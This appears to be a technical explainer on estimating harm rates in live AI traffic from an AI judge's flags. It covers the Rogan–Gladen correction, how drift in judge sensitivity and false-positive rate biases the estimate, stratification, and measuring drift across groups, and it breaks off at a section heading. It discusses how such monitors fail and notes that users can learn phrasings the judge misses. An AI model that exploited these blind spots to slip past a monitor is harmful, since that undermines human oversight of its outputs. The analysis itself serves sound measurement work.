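# Allowing for drift in judge accuracy when estimating harm rates in live traffic

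## How judge flags become a harm rate, and what accuracy drift does to it

An AI judge is a language model or smaller classifier that reads another AI system's outputs and labels each one harmful or harmless. Companies that run large AI services rely on judges because they have too many conversations for people to read. The share of outputs a judge flags as harmful can differ from the share that is harmful, because every judge misses some harmful outputs and flags some harmless ones. The usual remedy is to have people label a few thousand outputs, measure the judge's rates of both kinds of error on them, and use those rates to convert the share flagged into an estimated harm rate.

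The conversion works if the judge errs as often on live traffic as it did on the labelled outputs. If it doesn't, the estimate is biased and the usual interval around it is too narrow, because the interval accounts only for random variation in which outputs were sampled. To allow for a change in the judge's accuracy, statisticians can treat the labelled sample as smaller than it is, describe the change with a probability distribution, set limits on it, or label a fresh random sample of live traffic. All four methods start from the same algebra.

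*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that harmful outputs can be rare for a "safe" model and still occur at the scale of a deployment, and it lists the fallibility of AI judges among the sources of error in its estimates. A harm rate of 0.5% means 5,000 harmful outputs per million, but it is lower than the false alarm rate of many judges.

### From flags to a harm rate

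Live traffic is the stream of outputs that a service produces for its users. The harm rate, θ, is the share of those outputs that human labellers, applying a written standard, would call harmful. The flag rate, p, is the share that the judge flags as harmful. The judge's sensitivity, s, is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. (Medical writers prefer specificity, which is 1 − f.) Live traffic lacks true labels, so analysts estimate s and f from a validation set of outputs that both the judge and human labellers have marked, either before deployment or separately from it.

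Flags come from two places. A share θ of live outputs is harmful, and the judge flags a fraction s of them. The remaining share, 1 − θ, is harmless, and the judge flags a fraction f of that. So

p = sθ + f(1 − θ).

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in θ gives p = f + (s − f)θ. In this form f is a floor: a service with no harmful outputs at all would still show a flag rate of f. Each additional point of harm lifts the flag rate by s − f points. Subtracting the floor and dividing by the slope recovers the harm rate:

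θ = (p − f) / (s − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The denominator, s − f, is Youden's J, which measures how well the judge distinguishes harmful outputs from harmless ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless outputs at the same rate.

The correction fails at J = 0 because the flag rate then equals f whatever the true rate is, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe a similar case in *Catching One in Five*. A deployed food-ordering agent's automatic quality gate failed none of 100 conversation rounds in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and hard-coded checks, and did not use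 the AI judge's quality scores, so the fault lay more in how the system was connected than in the AI's judgement. Even so, no correction can recover a defect rate from such a gate's flag rate of zero.

### The running example

Take an invented service that produces 1,000,000 outputs in a month. The judge flags 15,000 of them, so p = 1.5%. Before launch, human labellers and the judge both went through 5,500 outputs. The humans called 500 of these harmful, and the judge flagged 450 of the 500, which puts s at 0.90. They called the other 5,000 harmless, and the judge flagged 50 of the 5,000, which puts f at 0.01. Then J = 0.89 and

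θ = (0.015 − 0.010) / 0.89 = 0.0056, or 0.56%.

About 5,600 of the million outputs are harmful, and the judge flags some 5,060 of them. The other 9,940 flags are on harmless outputs. The judge wrongly flags only 1% of harmless outputs, but there are 177 harmless outputs for every harmful one, so about two-thirds of all flags are false alarms.

Quoting the raw flag rate would therefore overstate the harm rate almost threefold. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below f / (f + 1 − s) and too low when it is above. (Their paper concerns the share of a model's answers that are correct, but the same algebra applies to the share that are harmful.) In the example this threshold is about 9%, so this judge's raw flag rate overestimates the harm rate for any service where that rate is in the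 low single digits.

### The standard interval

The correction takes in three estimated numbers, and each brings sampling error with it. With n live outputs, m harmful validation outputs and r harmless ones, the variance of the estimated harm rate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/r + θ² s(1 − s)/m ] / (s − f)².

Rogan and Gladen gave this formula in their original paper, and Lee and colleagues rederive it for AI judges. Each term in the brackets is the ordinary variance of a proportion, multiplied by a weight for how strongly that proportion affects the estimate. The example gives these values.

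| Source of sampling error | Term in the brackets | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate, from 1,000,000 live outputs | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.7% |
| False-positive rate, from 5,000 harmless outputs | 1.96 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.0% |
| Sensitivity, from 500 harmful outputs | 5.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.3% |

Dividing the sum by 0.89² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.158 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from about 0.25% to 0.87%.

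Nearly all of that width comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate, f. The validation set gives an estimate of 1.0%, but fifty flags in 5,000 outputs are consistent with rates from roughly 0.7% to 1.3%. Because f is subtracted from a flag rate of only 1.5%, even this small range has a large effect on the harm estimate. The sensitivity is less precisely measured, but its variance term is multiplied by θ², which is tiny when harm is rare.

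Disease surveys have the same problem. Edwards and colleagues work through an HIV survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive on a rapid test whose specificity had been estimated from 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, and on their formula about four-fifths of the variance comes from those 32 people. In *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) use Spain's national COVID-19 antibody survey, where about 5% of some 61,000 people tested positive. The prevalence interval is far wider when they allow for uncertainty in the test's accuracy than when they treat it as known, because the published specificity is 100% with an interval down to 96.5%. At the published sensitivity of 82.1%, a specificity of 100% implies a prevalence of 6.1%, while 96.5% implies 1.9%.

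The plain formula works less well with small samples because it treats the estimate as normally distributed. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* describes the interval that Rogan and Gladen built on this approximation as known to perform poorly. Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2023), in the *Journal of Applied Statistics*, warn that large-sample methods and the conventional bootstrap may both fail when a disease is rare and false positives could account for the positive tests. The common fix is an interval published by Lang and Reiczigel in 2014, which Lee and colleagues recommend for AI judges. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each validation count, adds about two of each to the live count, and shifts the centre very slightly. In the example, it runs from 0.23% to 0.85%, compared with 0.25% to 0.87% for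 the plain interval. The fix makes little difference with fifty false positives, so the plain interval will serve as the reference point.

Both versions account for chance in which live outputs the service produced and in which harmful and harmless outputs entered the validation set. They do not account for mistakes by the human labellers or for any difference between the judge's accuracy in validation and its accuracy in use.

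This last omission hides an assumption, which is stronger in some derivations than in others. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that outputs are chosen at random for human labelling, so that labelled and unlabelled outputs come from one population. Lee and colleagues assume only that the judge flags harmful outputs at the same rate in the validation set as in live traffic, and that its flag rate for harmless outputs also matches between the two. Harm itself can be far more common in the validation set, as it is in the example (9% against 0.56%). Their method is vulnerable because it relies on those flag rates staying the same. When they simulated a judge whose accuracy stayed fixed, their 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time over 10,000 repetitions.

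### Why accuracy depends on the cases

s and f can vary with the traffic being judged, even if the judge stays the same. Medical researchers have long recognized this problem in diagnostic tests. They call it the spectrum effect: the same test has different sensitivity and specificity in different populations. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who observed that a study with too narrow a range of sick and healthy people can misrepresent how a test performs in practice.

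Doctors define many diseases by a cut-off on a continuous scale. Diabetes, for instance, can mean a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L or more. The test measures the underlying quantity with some error, which rarely matters for a person far above the cut-off but can easily put a person just above it on the wrong side. Sensitivity is an average over everyone who has the disease, so it depends on how many of them are near the cut-off. Specificity likewise depends on how many healthy people are near it.

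Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this with two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. Sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95% when the underlying values followed a single bell curve, with many people close to the cut-off. When the values formed two separate humps, the figures were 98% and 99%. The researchers give the example of a pregnancy test, which would look more accurate among women at an antenatal clinic and the friends who came with them than in the wider community, which includes women in the first days of pregnancy.

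Harm has the same structure. Some outputs are clearly harmful and some are clearly harmless, while others fall in between, such as dark fiction, partial answers to questions about drugs, and advice that is dangerous only to certain readers. A validation set of blatant attacks and everyday small talk resembles the simulation with two humps. Live traffic may contain many more borderline cases, and the judge would then make errors more often on it even though the judge had not changed.

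The direction of the change is hard to predict. Usher-Smith and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that a test typically loses sensitivity and gains specificity when it moves to a population where the disease is rarer. But their hypothetical test for bacterial infection is an exception. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 97% in a study comparing infected hospital patients with controls from an orthopaedic clinic, but 72% and 92% in a study of the general population, where 10% are infected. Both figures fall because the orthopaedic patients were unusually easy to tell apart from the infected ones. Similarly, a validation set whose harmless examples are too easy to tell apart from the harmful ones would understate a judge's false-positive rate, which is measured on those harmless examples.

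### The bias from accuracy drift

Accuracy drift is the difference between the judge's s and f on live traffic and their values in the population behind the validation set. Its effect on the estimate has an exact form. Write s₀ and f₀ for the validation values, J₀ for s₀ − f₀, and s₁ and f₁ for the live values. The live flag rate is s₁θ + f₁(1 − θ). The analyst, who knows only the validation values, subtracts f₀ from this and divides by J₀. Taking the true θ away from the result leaves

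bias = [ θ(s₁ − s₀) + (1 − θ)(f₁ − f₀) ] / J₀.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) proves this as its first theorem, stated in terms of specificity and the success rates of AI agents. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives an equivalent formula for a judge whose error rates are measured on one model's answers and used to correct the estimate for another. The formula gives the limiting bias, which is the error that remains when every sample is large enough to make chance error negligible.

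The term θ(s₁ − s₀) is the change in the flag rate that comes from harmful outputs. If the judge catches fewer of them than before, the flag rate falls, and the analyst mistakes this for a drop in harm. The term (1 − θ)(f₁ − f₀) is the change that comes from harmless outputs. More false alarms raise the flag rate, which the analyst mistakes for a rise in harm. Each change in judge accuracy is weighted by the share of traffic it applies to. The bias is zero if and only if the two terms cancel.

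The correction divides by J₀ to convert changes in the flag rate back to the scale of harm. A weak judge's flag rate moves only slightly as harm goes from low to high, so every change has to be magnified a lot, including changes caused by drift. The magnification is only 1.12 when J₀ = 0.89, but with J₀ = 0.30, half a percentage point of extra false alarms would become 1.7 points of apparent harm.

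Ameur and colleagues add that the drift in sensitivity equals the covariance, over harmful validation cases, between how over-represented a kind of case is in the new population and how sensitive the judge is to that kind. The same holds for specificity. Live traffic can therefore look very different from the validation set without causing bias, if the judge does equally well on the kinds of output that have become more common and those that have become rarer.

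Fiedler's experiments show how large the error can be with real judges. Two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers, and a judge then assessed their reasoning. Fiedler estimated the judge's error rates on Qwen's labelled answers and used them to correct the judge's verdicts on Gemma's. In biology, with Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6%, but the corrected estimate was 24.4%, with a 95% interval from 0 to 44.4%. J₀ was only 0.38, and the judge was much less sensitive to Gemma's correct answers than to Qwen's. According to the formula, the measured differences account for about 46 of the 52 points of error. The correction also reversed the comparison between the models. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen but was estimated to be 33 points less accurate, with an interval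 far from zero.

### Why the false-positive rate matters most

In Fiedler's biology case most answers were correct, so drift in sensitivity caused most of the error. Harm is rare in live traffic, so drift in the false-positive rate matters much more. With a harm rate θ of 0.56%, drift in the false-positive rate f has 177 times the weight of drift in sensitivity s. A rise of 0.1 percentage points in f affects the estimate as much as a change of almost 18 points in s, so the two are unlikely to cancel.

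In the running example, the flag rate is 1.5% and the analyst reports a harm rate of 0.56%. What would the true harm rate be if the judge's live accuracy differed from its validation accuracy?

| Live false-positive rate | Live sensitivity | Harm rate that yields a 1.5% flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 0.90 | 0.56% |
| 0.5% | 0.90 | 1.12% |
| 1.25% | 0.90 | 0.28% |
| 1.5% | 0.90 | 0% |
| 1.0% | 0.80 | 0.63% |
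| 1.0% | 0.50 | 1.02% |

If the false-positive rate has risen from 1.0% to 1.5%, all 15,000 flags are false alarms and the service has no harmful outputs. Few teams would notice this change by reading a sample of conversations, because it adds only one mistake per 200 harmless outputs. A fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 doubles the share of harmful outputs that the judge misses, but raises the estimated harm rate only from 0.56% to 0.63%.

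A live false-positive rate of 1.28% would be enough to put the true harm rate at the standard interval's lower end, 0.25%. To put it at the upper end, 0.87%, through sensitivity alone, s would have to fall from 0.90 to about 0.58. While harm is this rare, sensitivity has much less effect on the estimated rate than the false-positive rate does, though it still determines how many harmful outputs get past the judge.

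The same thing happens with the infection test from the spectrum effect example. Suppose an analyst corrects survey results from the general population using the hospital figures, which overstate the test's accuracy in that population. At the true prevalence of 10%, the missed cases and the extra false alarms largely offset each other, and the estimate is 12%. If only 1% of people were infected and the test's accuracy were the same, the estimate would be 6%.

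Drift occasionally shows up as an impossible harm rate. If the live flag rate were 0.8%, below the validation false-positive rate of 1.0%, the correction would return a harm rate of −0.22%. Edwards and colleagues note that such values can arise when the validation data do not carry over to the population under study. But sampling error in f can also produce them, and software often truncates them to zero, which hides the warning sign. A rise in f produces no impossible value because it raises the flag rate, just as an increase in harm would.

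### More labels from the same source

More labels from the same source as the old ones narrow a wide interval by sharpening the estimates of the validation values, s₀ and f₀, but they provide no information about s₁ or f₁. In the running example, ten times as many validation labels with the same error rates would shrink the interval to between 0.46% and 0.66%. A hundred times as many, over half a million labels, would shrink it to between 0.52% and 0.60%. If the live false-positive rate is 1.5%, the true harm rate is zero in all of these cases.

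Under drift, a larger validation set makes the interval less likely to contain the true harm rate. If the live false-positive rate is 1.2% rather than 1.0%, with sensitivity unchanged, the estimate is biased by 0.22 percentage points. With the original 5,500 labels, the standard error is 0.16 points, and a nominal 95% interval would contain the true harm rate about 71% of the time. With 55,000 labels, the standard error falls to 0.05 points but the bias is unchanged, so coverage falls to about 1%.

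Ameur and colleagues tested an extreme case of this in a simulation of four AI agents whose judge was more accurate on some kinds of task record than on others. They gave the correction the exact average sensitivity and specificity for the validation population, as if they had unlimited labels. The 95% intervals contained the true success rate 1.6% of the time, the worst bias was 24.5 points, and in 250 repetitions the corrected scores never put the four agents in the right order. The benchmark was partly synthetic, so the size of the failure reflects how much drift they built in. But drift was clearly the cause, because the simulation was designed to have no error in the validation figures.

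Using more computing power does not reliably reduce bias either. Calling the judge several times on each output and taking the majority verdict makes it more consistent, but Ameur and colleagues show that this raises its accuracy only on the kinds of cases it already gets right more than half the time. It lowers accuracy on the kinds it usually gets wrong, so the bias can grow or shrink.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) shows the problem in practice, with only 48 labelled examples for each of the two conditions it compared. The corrected interval included zero, and the paper drew no headline result from it. The paper notes that a larger labelled sample would have narrowed the interval, but the correction would still have assumed that error rates measured on one set of outputs hold for another.

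## Separating changes in harm rate, traffic mix and judge accuracy

Suppose the flag rate in the running example rises from 1.5% to 2.0% the following month. If s and f are still 0.90 and 0.01, the harm rate has doubled from 0.56% to 1.12%. If f has risen to 1.5%, the harm rate is still about 0.56%. An interval that covers both possibilities would be safe, but wider than necessary if the team can find out why f rose. Part of the drift in accuracy often has a visible cause, such as a larger share of long conversations or an update to the judge. Analysts can correct for that part, often with labels they already have, and widen the interval only for the drift they cannot explain.

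### Four changes that move the flag rate

The simplest change is in the harm rate. Harmful outputs become more or less common, but the kinds of harmful and harmless outputs stay the same. This leaves s and f unchanged, so the Rogan–Gladen correction needs no adjustment.

The traffic mix can also change, as users bring new topics, write in other languages or hold longer conversations. This changes s and f through the spectrum effect, even if the judge remains equally accurate on each kind of output. Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of three judges that decided whether web-browsing agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of task records, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Long records may be harder to judge for other reasons too, so these figures do not show that length causes the drop.

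A new judge model or an edited judge prompt changes s and f even on outputs identical to those in the validation set. The team running the service may not know about the change if an outside provider hosts the judge and updates it.

Finally, the target model (the AI system whose outputs the judge reads) can change. Landesberg and Narayan point out in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) that the judge's errors can shift even if the prompts stay the same, because a new model may answer in a style that the judge misreads. They had five model configurations answer 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots. A cheap judge scored the answers, and a mapping fitted on one configuration converted its scores to the scale of a stronger reference model. The mapping worked well for a second run of the same model, a larger model and one with a different system prompt.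 For a configuration that gave deliberately poor answers, it overstated quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Users who adapt to the judge cause a similar problem. If they learn which phrasings the judge misses, s decreases for the harmful outputs they obtain, while the topics and lengths of their conversations may look the same as before.

### What each estimator holds constant

Any method that combines live flags with old labels must assume that something measured in validation still holds. Lee and colleagues compare five estimators by the quantity each treats as constant. The last column of the table below applies each estimator to the running example.

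| Estimator | What must hold | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw flag rate | The harm rate equals the flag rate | 1.5% |
| Validation labels alone | The harm rate is the same in validation and live traffic | 9.1% |
| Difference estimator | The gap between harm rate and flag rate is the same | 1.5% |
| Conditional calibration | The harmful share of flagged outputs is the same, and so is that of unflagged outputs | 2.3% |
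| Rogan–Gladen correction | s and f are the same | 0.56% |

The validation labels alone can't be used to estimate the live harm rate, because the team deliberately made 9% of the validation set harmful outputs. The difference estimator takes the live flag rate and adds the harm rate minus the flag rate in the validation set. It is the basis of prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that combine a few human labels with many machine predictions. In the example, humans labeled 500 of the 5,500 validation outputs harmful and the judge also flagged 500, because its 50 misses offset its 50 false alarms. The adjustment is therefore zero, and the estimator returns the raw flag rate. In live traffic, where harm is much rarer, false alarms far outnumber misses.

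Conditional calibration estimates the harm rate from the shares of flagged and unflagged outputs that are harmful. In validation, 450 of the 500 flagged outputs were harmful, as were 50 of the 5,000 unflagged ones. Applying those shares to live traffic, where the judge flags 1.5% of outputs, gives a harm rate of 0.015 × 0.90 + 0.985 × 0.01, or 2.3%. But if the judge still flags the same share of harmful outputs (s) and of harmless outputs (f) as in validation, only about a third of live flags are right. The chance that a flagged output is harmful depends on how common harm is, so it changes with the harm rate even when s and f stay the same.

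Lee and colleagues checked this in a simulation. They fixed the true rate in the test data at 50%, varied the rate in the validation data from 25% to 75%, and kept the judge's behaviour the same. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased throughout. The three other estimators that use validation data were biased whenever the two rates differed, and the raw rate was biased in every case. For a judge with s = 0.90 and f = 0.30, the values in the paper's main simulation, a validation rate of 25% would give a difference estimate of 40% and a conditional estimate of 32% when the true rate is 50%.

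Landesberg and Narayan tested the same claim on real preferences, although their own method, score calibration, competes with the Rogan–Gladen correction. Score calibration maps each judge score to the average reference label at that score, which amounts to conditional calibration with a continuous score in place of a flag. In the test data, people preferred the first of two chatbot answers about 51% of the time. When the researchers set that share to 30% in the calibration data, the score calibration estimate was 0.14 too low, and at 70% it was 0.14 too high. The average absolute bias of the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed below 0.007. When the shares matched, score calibration was more accurate, with a typical error of 0.009 against 0.032. It uses the full score and avoids dividing by Youden's J, which averaged only 0.41 for this judge.

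Both tests support the Rogan–Gladen correction when the harm rate changes, but neither covers accuracy drift. Lee and colleagues kept error rates constant in their simulation. Landesberg and Narayan changed how many examples of each class the calibration data contained, which does not change s and f as long as the kinds of example within each class stay the same.

Conditional calibration also sometimes rests on the better assumption. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (Xu, Paek and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that estimates how often users see certain categories of content. A language model labels a sample once, and the system records what share of the content in each range of classifier scores belongs to the category. It then weights those shares by how much of the content each group of users saw falls in each range. In one experiment,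 Pinterest removed content that scored above a cut-off. The share belonging to the category at each remaining score stays the same, but the classifier's sensitivity on the remaining content changes because the high-scoring members of the category are gone.

In that experiment, the score method estimated that prevalence fell by 1.03 percentage points, while fresh labelling estimated a fall of 0.70. The score method got the direction right but overstated the fall by almost half, though this comparison is only a rough guide because Pinterest altered the published figures for confidentiality. A service that blocks outputs based on the judge's own score has the same problem, because the validation values of s and f do not describe the traffic that gets through.

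### Correcting for a changed mix

If the mix has changed and the judge's accuracy on each kind of output has not, the remedy is to divide traffic into strata, such as languages or ranges of length, and correct each one separately. Lee and colleagues suggest this as an extension of their method, and Ameur and colleagues prove when it recovers the true rate. Write w for a stratum's share of live traffic and give each stratum its own p, s and f. Then

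θ = sum over strata of w × (p − f) / (s − f).

Suppose, for this calculation only, that each conversation in the running example is either short or long. The counts below add up to the original validation set and the original 15,000 live flags.

| | Short conversations | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless validation outputs flagged | 20 of 4,000 (f = 0.5%) | 30 of 1,000 (f = 3.0%) |
| Harmful validation outputs flagged | 285 of 300 (s = 0.95) | 165 of 200 (s = 0.825) |
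| Share of live traffic | 70% | 30% |
| Live flag rate | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| Corrected harm rate | 0.11% | 0.75% |

Weighting the two corrected rates by traffic gives 0.7 × 0.11% + 0.3 × 0.75% = 0.30%, compared with 0.56% from the pooled correction. Long conversations make up 20% of the harmless validation outputs but 30% of live traffic. This difference alone raises the average false-positive rate from 1.0% to 1.25%, even though the judge has not become worse at either kind of conversation.

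An analyst could have found the new f almost exactly by weighting the two false-positive rates by traffic share, because nearly all traffic is harmless. This weighting fails for s because long conversations are 30% of traffic but contain about 75% of the harmful outputs. The analyst can learn the 75% figure only by correcting each stratum first.

The stratified estimate is less precise than the pooled estimate, with a standard error of 0.22 percentage points against 0.16, and its 95% interval runs from below zero to 0.73%. Its variance is the sum of the strata's variances, each multiplied by w². About 86% of that variance comes from the false-positive rate in long conversations, which is estimated from only 1,000 labels. Another 4,000 labelled harmless long conversations with the same share of false alarms would cut the standard error to 0.12 points and narrow the interval to between 0.06%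 and 0.54%. More labels from the old source help here if accuracy within each stratum is stable, because the stratified correction then removes the bias that would remain in the pooled estimate.

An alternative is to leave the mix uncorrected and widen the pooled interval. Allowing f to move by 0.25 points in either direction adds 0.28 points to each end, so the interval would run from zero to 1.15%. It would contain 0.30%, but it would still be centred on the wrong value and would include harm rates almost four times as high.

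### Where stratification runs out of labels

Ameur and colleagues' result requires the validation set to contain both harmful and harmless outputs from every stratum that live traffic reaches, and the judge must be able to tell them apart in each stratum. The correction for each stratum divides by the judge's J in that stratum, so a judge that is good on average can still give a very inaccurate estimate for a language where its J is small. Within each stratum, the judge must also be as accurate on live outputs as it was in validation.

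The number of labels needed grows quickly with the number of strata. Ameur and colleagues simulated agents whose task records fell into 48 cells, defined by four lengths, four task families and three levels of tool use. They counted a cell as supported if the validation data included at least five successes and five failures from that cell. In unsupported cells, the correction used pooled error rates instead.

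| Validation labels | Target traffic in supported cells | Mean absolute error of the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 20.9% | 18.8 points |
| 1,200 | 42.1% | 15.8 points |
| 2,400 | 64.3% | 11.9 points |
| 4,800 | 80.5% | 7.7 points |

Even with eight times as many labels, a fifth of the traffic still lacked adequate support. Labelling a random 12% of the target records kept the error at about 2 points throughout.

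Rare harm makes the shortage worse. At a harm rate of 0.56%, a team would have to label about 890 random outputs from a stratum to expect five harmful ones. Most teams will look for harmful examples in other ways, which can distort the estimate of s. If they read only what the judge has flagged, they will find only harm that the judge caught, and its sensitivity will appear to be 100%. If they write attacks themselves, the attacks may be easier to recognize than what real users do. For a stratum with no usable labels, bounding the harm rate is safer than borrowing s and f from elsewhere.

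If strata are broad, the traffic mix can change within each one. For example, long conversations might come to include more fiction and less customer support, and f for that stratum would drift even though its share of traffic stayed at 30%. Narrow strata reduce that risk but leave too few labels in each.

Weighting individual outputs, like sorting them into strata, can only correct for differences that the analyst has measured. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied whether a recalibration of judge scores fitted on one task carries over to another. They prove that weighting the old examples by how much more common each input is in the new task recovers the error on the new task exactly, if identical inputs would get the same labels in both tasks and the old data cover every kind of input in the new one. In practice the weights have to be estimated, and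 Afrin and Shihab used a classifier based on word frequencies in the questions. The method worked on shifts they had constructed to test it but failed across real tasks, and they traced the failure to the use of word frequencies to represent the text.

### What a fixed labelled set can detect

A change in the judge is the easiest cause to check. The team keeps its validation outputs and their human labels, scores the outputs again with the current judge, and compares the new verdicts with the old ones. Suppose the judge used to flag 50 of the 5,000 harmless outputs and now flags 75, because it added 30 flags and dropped 5. If the judge were only inconsistent from run to run, it should add and drop flags about equally often, and a split of 30 to 5 is more than four standard errors from even. Rescoring the same outputs is more sensitive than comparing two separate samples because the cases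 do not vary. Separate samples of 5,000 with 50 and 75 flags would differ by only 2.2 standard errors.

The rescored set also gives the new f, 1.5%, which the team can use to correct the estimate. If s is still 0.90, a live flag rate of 2.0% corresponds to a harm rate of about 0.56%. The apparent doubling of harm described at the start of the section would then have come entirely from the judge, and the team could show this without any new human labels.

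The same check cannot detect whether new outputs are harder to judge. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) explains that the rescoring result depends only on the judge and the fixed outputs. If the judge has not changed and gives the same verdict every time, it will flag the same 450 harmful and 50 harmless outputs each month, whatever happens in live traffic. A stable score on the fixed set rules out a change in the judge's behaviour on those outputs, but f on live traffic could still have risen to 1.5%.

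Li measured how much this can matter when the target model changes. Three fixed judges read fixes that 35 coding agents wrote for 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues where running tests shows whether a fix works. Each judge's error rates differed between agents even after Li accounted for the task and for whether the fix had worked, so weighting by task would not have removed the difference. When Li compared successive versions of agents, the error in the estimated gap between two versions was 3.8 percentage points with uncorrected verdicts and 19.5 points after a Rogan–Gladen correction that used the older version's error rates. Some of that increase is noise, because the correction also magnifies sampling error in s and f.

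In a follow-up with eight configurations of another coding agent, the judges accepted a larger share of the failed fixes as the agents became more capable, and J fell. Li reports this only as an association. The equivalent for harm would be a newer model whose harmful outputs look more like acceptable ones. A fixed set collected from the older model would contain few such outputs.

Unlabelled live traffic cannot fill this gap either. Afrin and Shihab prove that two populations can have identical inputs and judge scores but different true labels, so any recalibration based on old labels and unlabelled new data must be off by at least 25 percentage points, on average, in one of them. Checking the traffic mix and rescoring the fixed set can account for some of the drift, but without human labels on live outputs, any estimate of the rest depends on assumptions.

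## Estimating how far accuracy could have moved

A team can estimate the drift it cannot explain by assuming that the judge's accuracy will vary in future about as much as it has across past settings. The drift standard deviation, τ, measures this variation as the typical distance between the judge's accuracy in one setting and its average over many settings, after removing sampling error. The false-positive rate and the sensitivity each have their own τ. Every method of widening the interval needs these values or a substitute for them, and many teams can estimate them from outputs they have already labelled.

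### Choosing the groups

The team divides its labelled outputs into groups, estimates s and f in each group, and looks at how much the estimates differ. The groups can be data sources, periods, versions of the target model or types of attack. The best grouping reflects the change the team expects. For example, a team about to launch a new target model would compare past versions, and a team about to open its service in new countries would compare languages. Attack types divide only the harmful outputs, so comparing them gives evidence about s but not about f.

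Small groups give estimates of f that are too noisy to reveal most drift worth finding. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an estimate from 200 harmless outputs has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. The labellers also have to apply the same standard to every group. If five of the 1,000 outputs they labelled harmless in one group were actually harmful, and the judge flagged all five, that group's f would look half a percentage point too high and the analyst would mistake a labelling difference for drift. A team that already corrects for traffic mix should apply the same correction to each group before comparing them. Otherwise it will count the drift due to traffic mix twice.

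### A calculation with five groups

Suppose the 5,500 validation outputs in the running example came from five successive versions of the target model, with 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful outputs from each. The totals are the same as before.

| Target-model version | Harmless outputs flagged, of 1,000 | Harmful outputs flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 (f = 0.8%) | 94 (s = 0.94) |
| B | 15 (f = 1.5%) | 81 (s = 0.81) |
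| C | 5 (f = 0.5%) | 96 (s = 0.96) |
| D | 12 (f = 1.2%) | 88 (s = 0.88) |
| E | 10 (f = 1.0%) | 91 (s = 0.91) |

The five false-positive rates would differ somewhat even if the judge were equally accurate on every version, because each rests on only 1,000 outputs. Subtracting the variance that chance alone would produce leaves the variance due to drift:

τ² = variance between the groups' rates − average sampling variance within a group.

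For f, the deviations from the 1.0% average are −0.2, 0.5, −0.5, 0.2 and 0 points. Their squares add up to 0.58, and dividing by four (one less than the number of groups) gives a variance of 0.145. The sampling variance of each rate is f(1 − f)/1,000, which averages 0.099 in the same units. Subtracting this from 0.145 leaves 0.046, so τ is the square root, 0.21 points. About two-thirds of the observed variance between versions was sampling noise. The same steps for s give 34.5 − 8.7 = 25.8, or a τ of 5.1 points. Medical statisticians use this subtraction when they combine trials, and they set τ to zero if the result is negative.

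Drift in f affects the estimated harm rate much more than drift in s. A typical drift in f changes the estimate by 0.21/0.89, or 0.24 points, which is more than the 0.16-point standard error from sampling. A typical drift in s changes it by only 0.03 points. The live month will also differ from the five-version average by slightly more than τ, because that average is based on only five draws. Multiplying by √(1 + 1/5) to account for this raises 0.21 to 0.23.

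### How uncertain τ is

Five groups provide very little information about the size of τ. If the groups' rates are roughly normally distributed, the sum of squared deviations, divided by the sum of τ² and the sampling variance, follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. A 95% interval for τ contains every value that puts this ratio between 0.48 and 11.1. For f, the interval runs from zero to 1.05 points, so the data are consistent with anything from no drift in the false-positive rate to typical drift as large as the rate itself. For s, the interval runs from 1.9 to 17 points.

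A judge with no drift in f would show at least this much variation across five groups about one time in five, so the variation would not be statistically significant. That would not rule out drift, because if τ were 0.21 points, the subtraction would give zero or less about two times in five. An estimate of zero from a handful of groups is therefore weak evidence that the judge is stable.

Extra groups help more than extra labels in each group, because τ describes differences between groups and only new groups provide more of those differences to measure. Suppose the team had 50,000 harmless labels and the subtraction still gave 0.21 points. The 95% interval for τ would be 0.10 to 0.67 points with five groups of 10,000, but 0.05 to 0.36 points with fifty groups of 1,000.

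A hierarchical model can include all of this uncertainty in its estimate of the harm rate. A team working by hand can run its calculation twice, once setting τ for f to 0.2 points and once to a pessimistic value such as 0.7, the upper end of an 80% interval from the five groups.

### Predicting each group from the others

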